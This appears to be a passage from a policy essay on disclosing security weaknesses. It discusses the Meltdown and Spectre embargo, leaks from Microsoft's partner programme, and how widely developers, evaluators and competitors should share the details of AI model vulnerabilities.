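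The embargo held for seven months and broke only six days before its planned end, which gave the largest companies time to prepare. Many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news and had to start work while attackers were reading the same reports. Intel had told some of its large customers in advance, but it later acknowledged to Congress that it hadn't told the US government's computer emergency team. The Wall Street Journal reported that the customers included Chinese companies, which led to suspicions that China's government had heard before the American one, though no public evidence shows that it did.

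### Microsoft's partners

Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given security companies details of software flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the fixes, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. These companies need enough detail to recognise an attack, which includes much of what an attacker would need to build one.

The programme has had at least one proven leak. In 2012 someone published code that exploited a Windows flaw and matched material Microsoft had given its partners. After an investigation, Microsoft announced that a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its nondisclosure agreement. The agreement had not prevented the leak, but it gave Microsoft grounds to expel the company, which it did.

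A larger leak may have happened in 2025. Microsoft says hackers began trying to exploit flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, as early as 7 July, the day before it released its first fixes. It had already told its partners about the flaws, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details. The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, and others could have found the flaws independently. Microsoft has not publicly identified a leaker.

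Microsoft nevertheless changed the programme. It stopped giving demonstration code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, where a 2021 rule requires this within 48 hours. Those partners now receive a written description when Microsoft releases the fix. This is sensible even if no partner leaked in 2025, because a company that obeys such a law will pass the information on however loyal its employees are. However, the partners' customers may have to wait longer for protection.

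### How widely to share

Supporters of wide sharing can point to the small cloud companies that had no warning of Meltdown and Spectre, and to METR's third visit to OpenAI, which corrected a picture based on less than a third of the relevant activity. Developers reply that an evaluator can lose control of its own systems, as METR nearly did in May 2026, and that a partner can break its contract, as DPTech did. These cases don't show how often sharing helps or how often it causes a leak.

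Sharing a secret with another organisation makes the secret safer only if the organisation's help removes more risk than its people and systems add. A company that can repair the weakness may easily meet this break-even condition, but an evaluator that only checks the developer's claims often won't. The condition covers only leaks, though. The value of an evaluator showing that a model is too dangerous to release could far outweigh a small increase in the chance that its findings leak.

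The two purposes also require different information. An evaluator can judge whether OpenAI's account of an incident is complete by reading transcripts on OpenAI's computers, without keeping copies. A competitor repairing the same weakness needs a test that works on its own systems, but doesn't need to know how OpenAI's executives responded. A government office deciding whether to warn the public may need neither the transcripts nor the test.

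An embargo is harder to arrange for many AI weaknesses than for software flaws, because the parties may not know how to repair the AI weakness. In the example of the unreleased model, the attack might still work on the agreed date, and publishing it would then help attackers. But if the parties kept moving the date, they would be keeping the secret indefinitely, with more people holding it than before. They could instead agree to announce by a fixed date that the weakness exists, and to publish the attack's steps only after a repair. Even the announcement could help a capable attacker, so it should reveal as little as possible about where to look. It would at least stop the companies from using an unfinished repair as a reason never to tell their customers.
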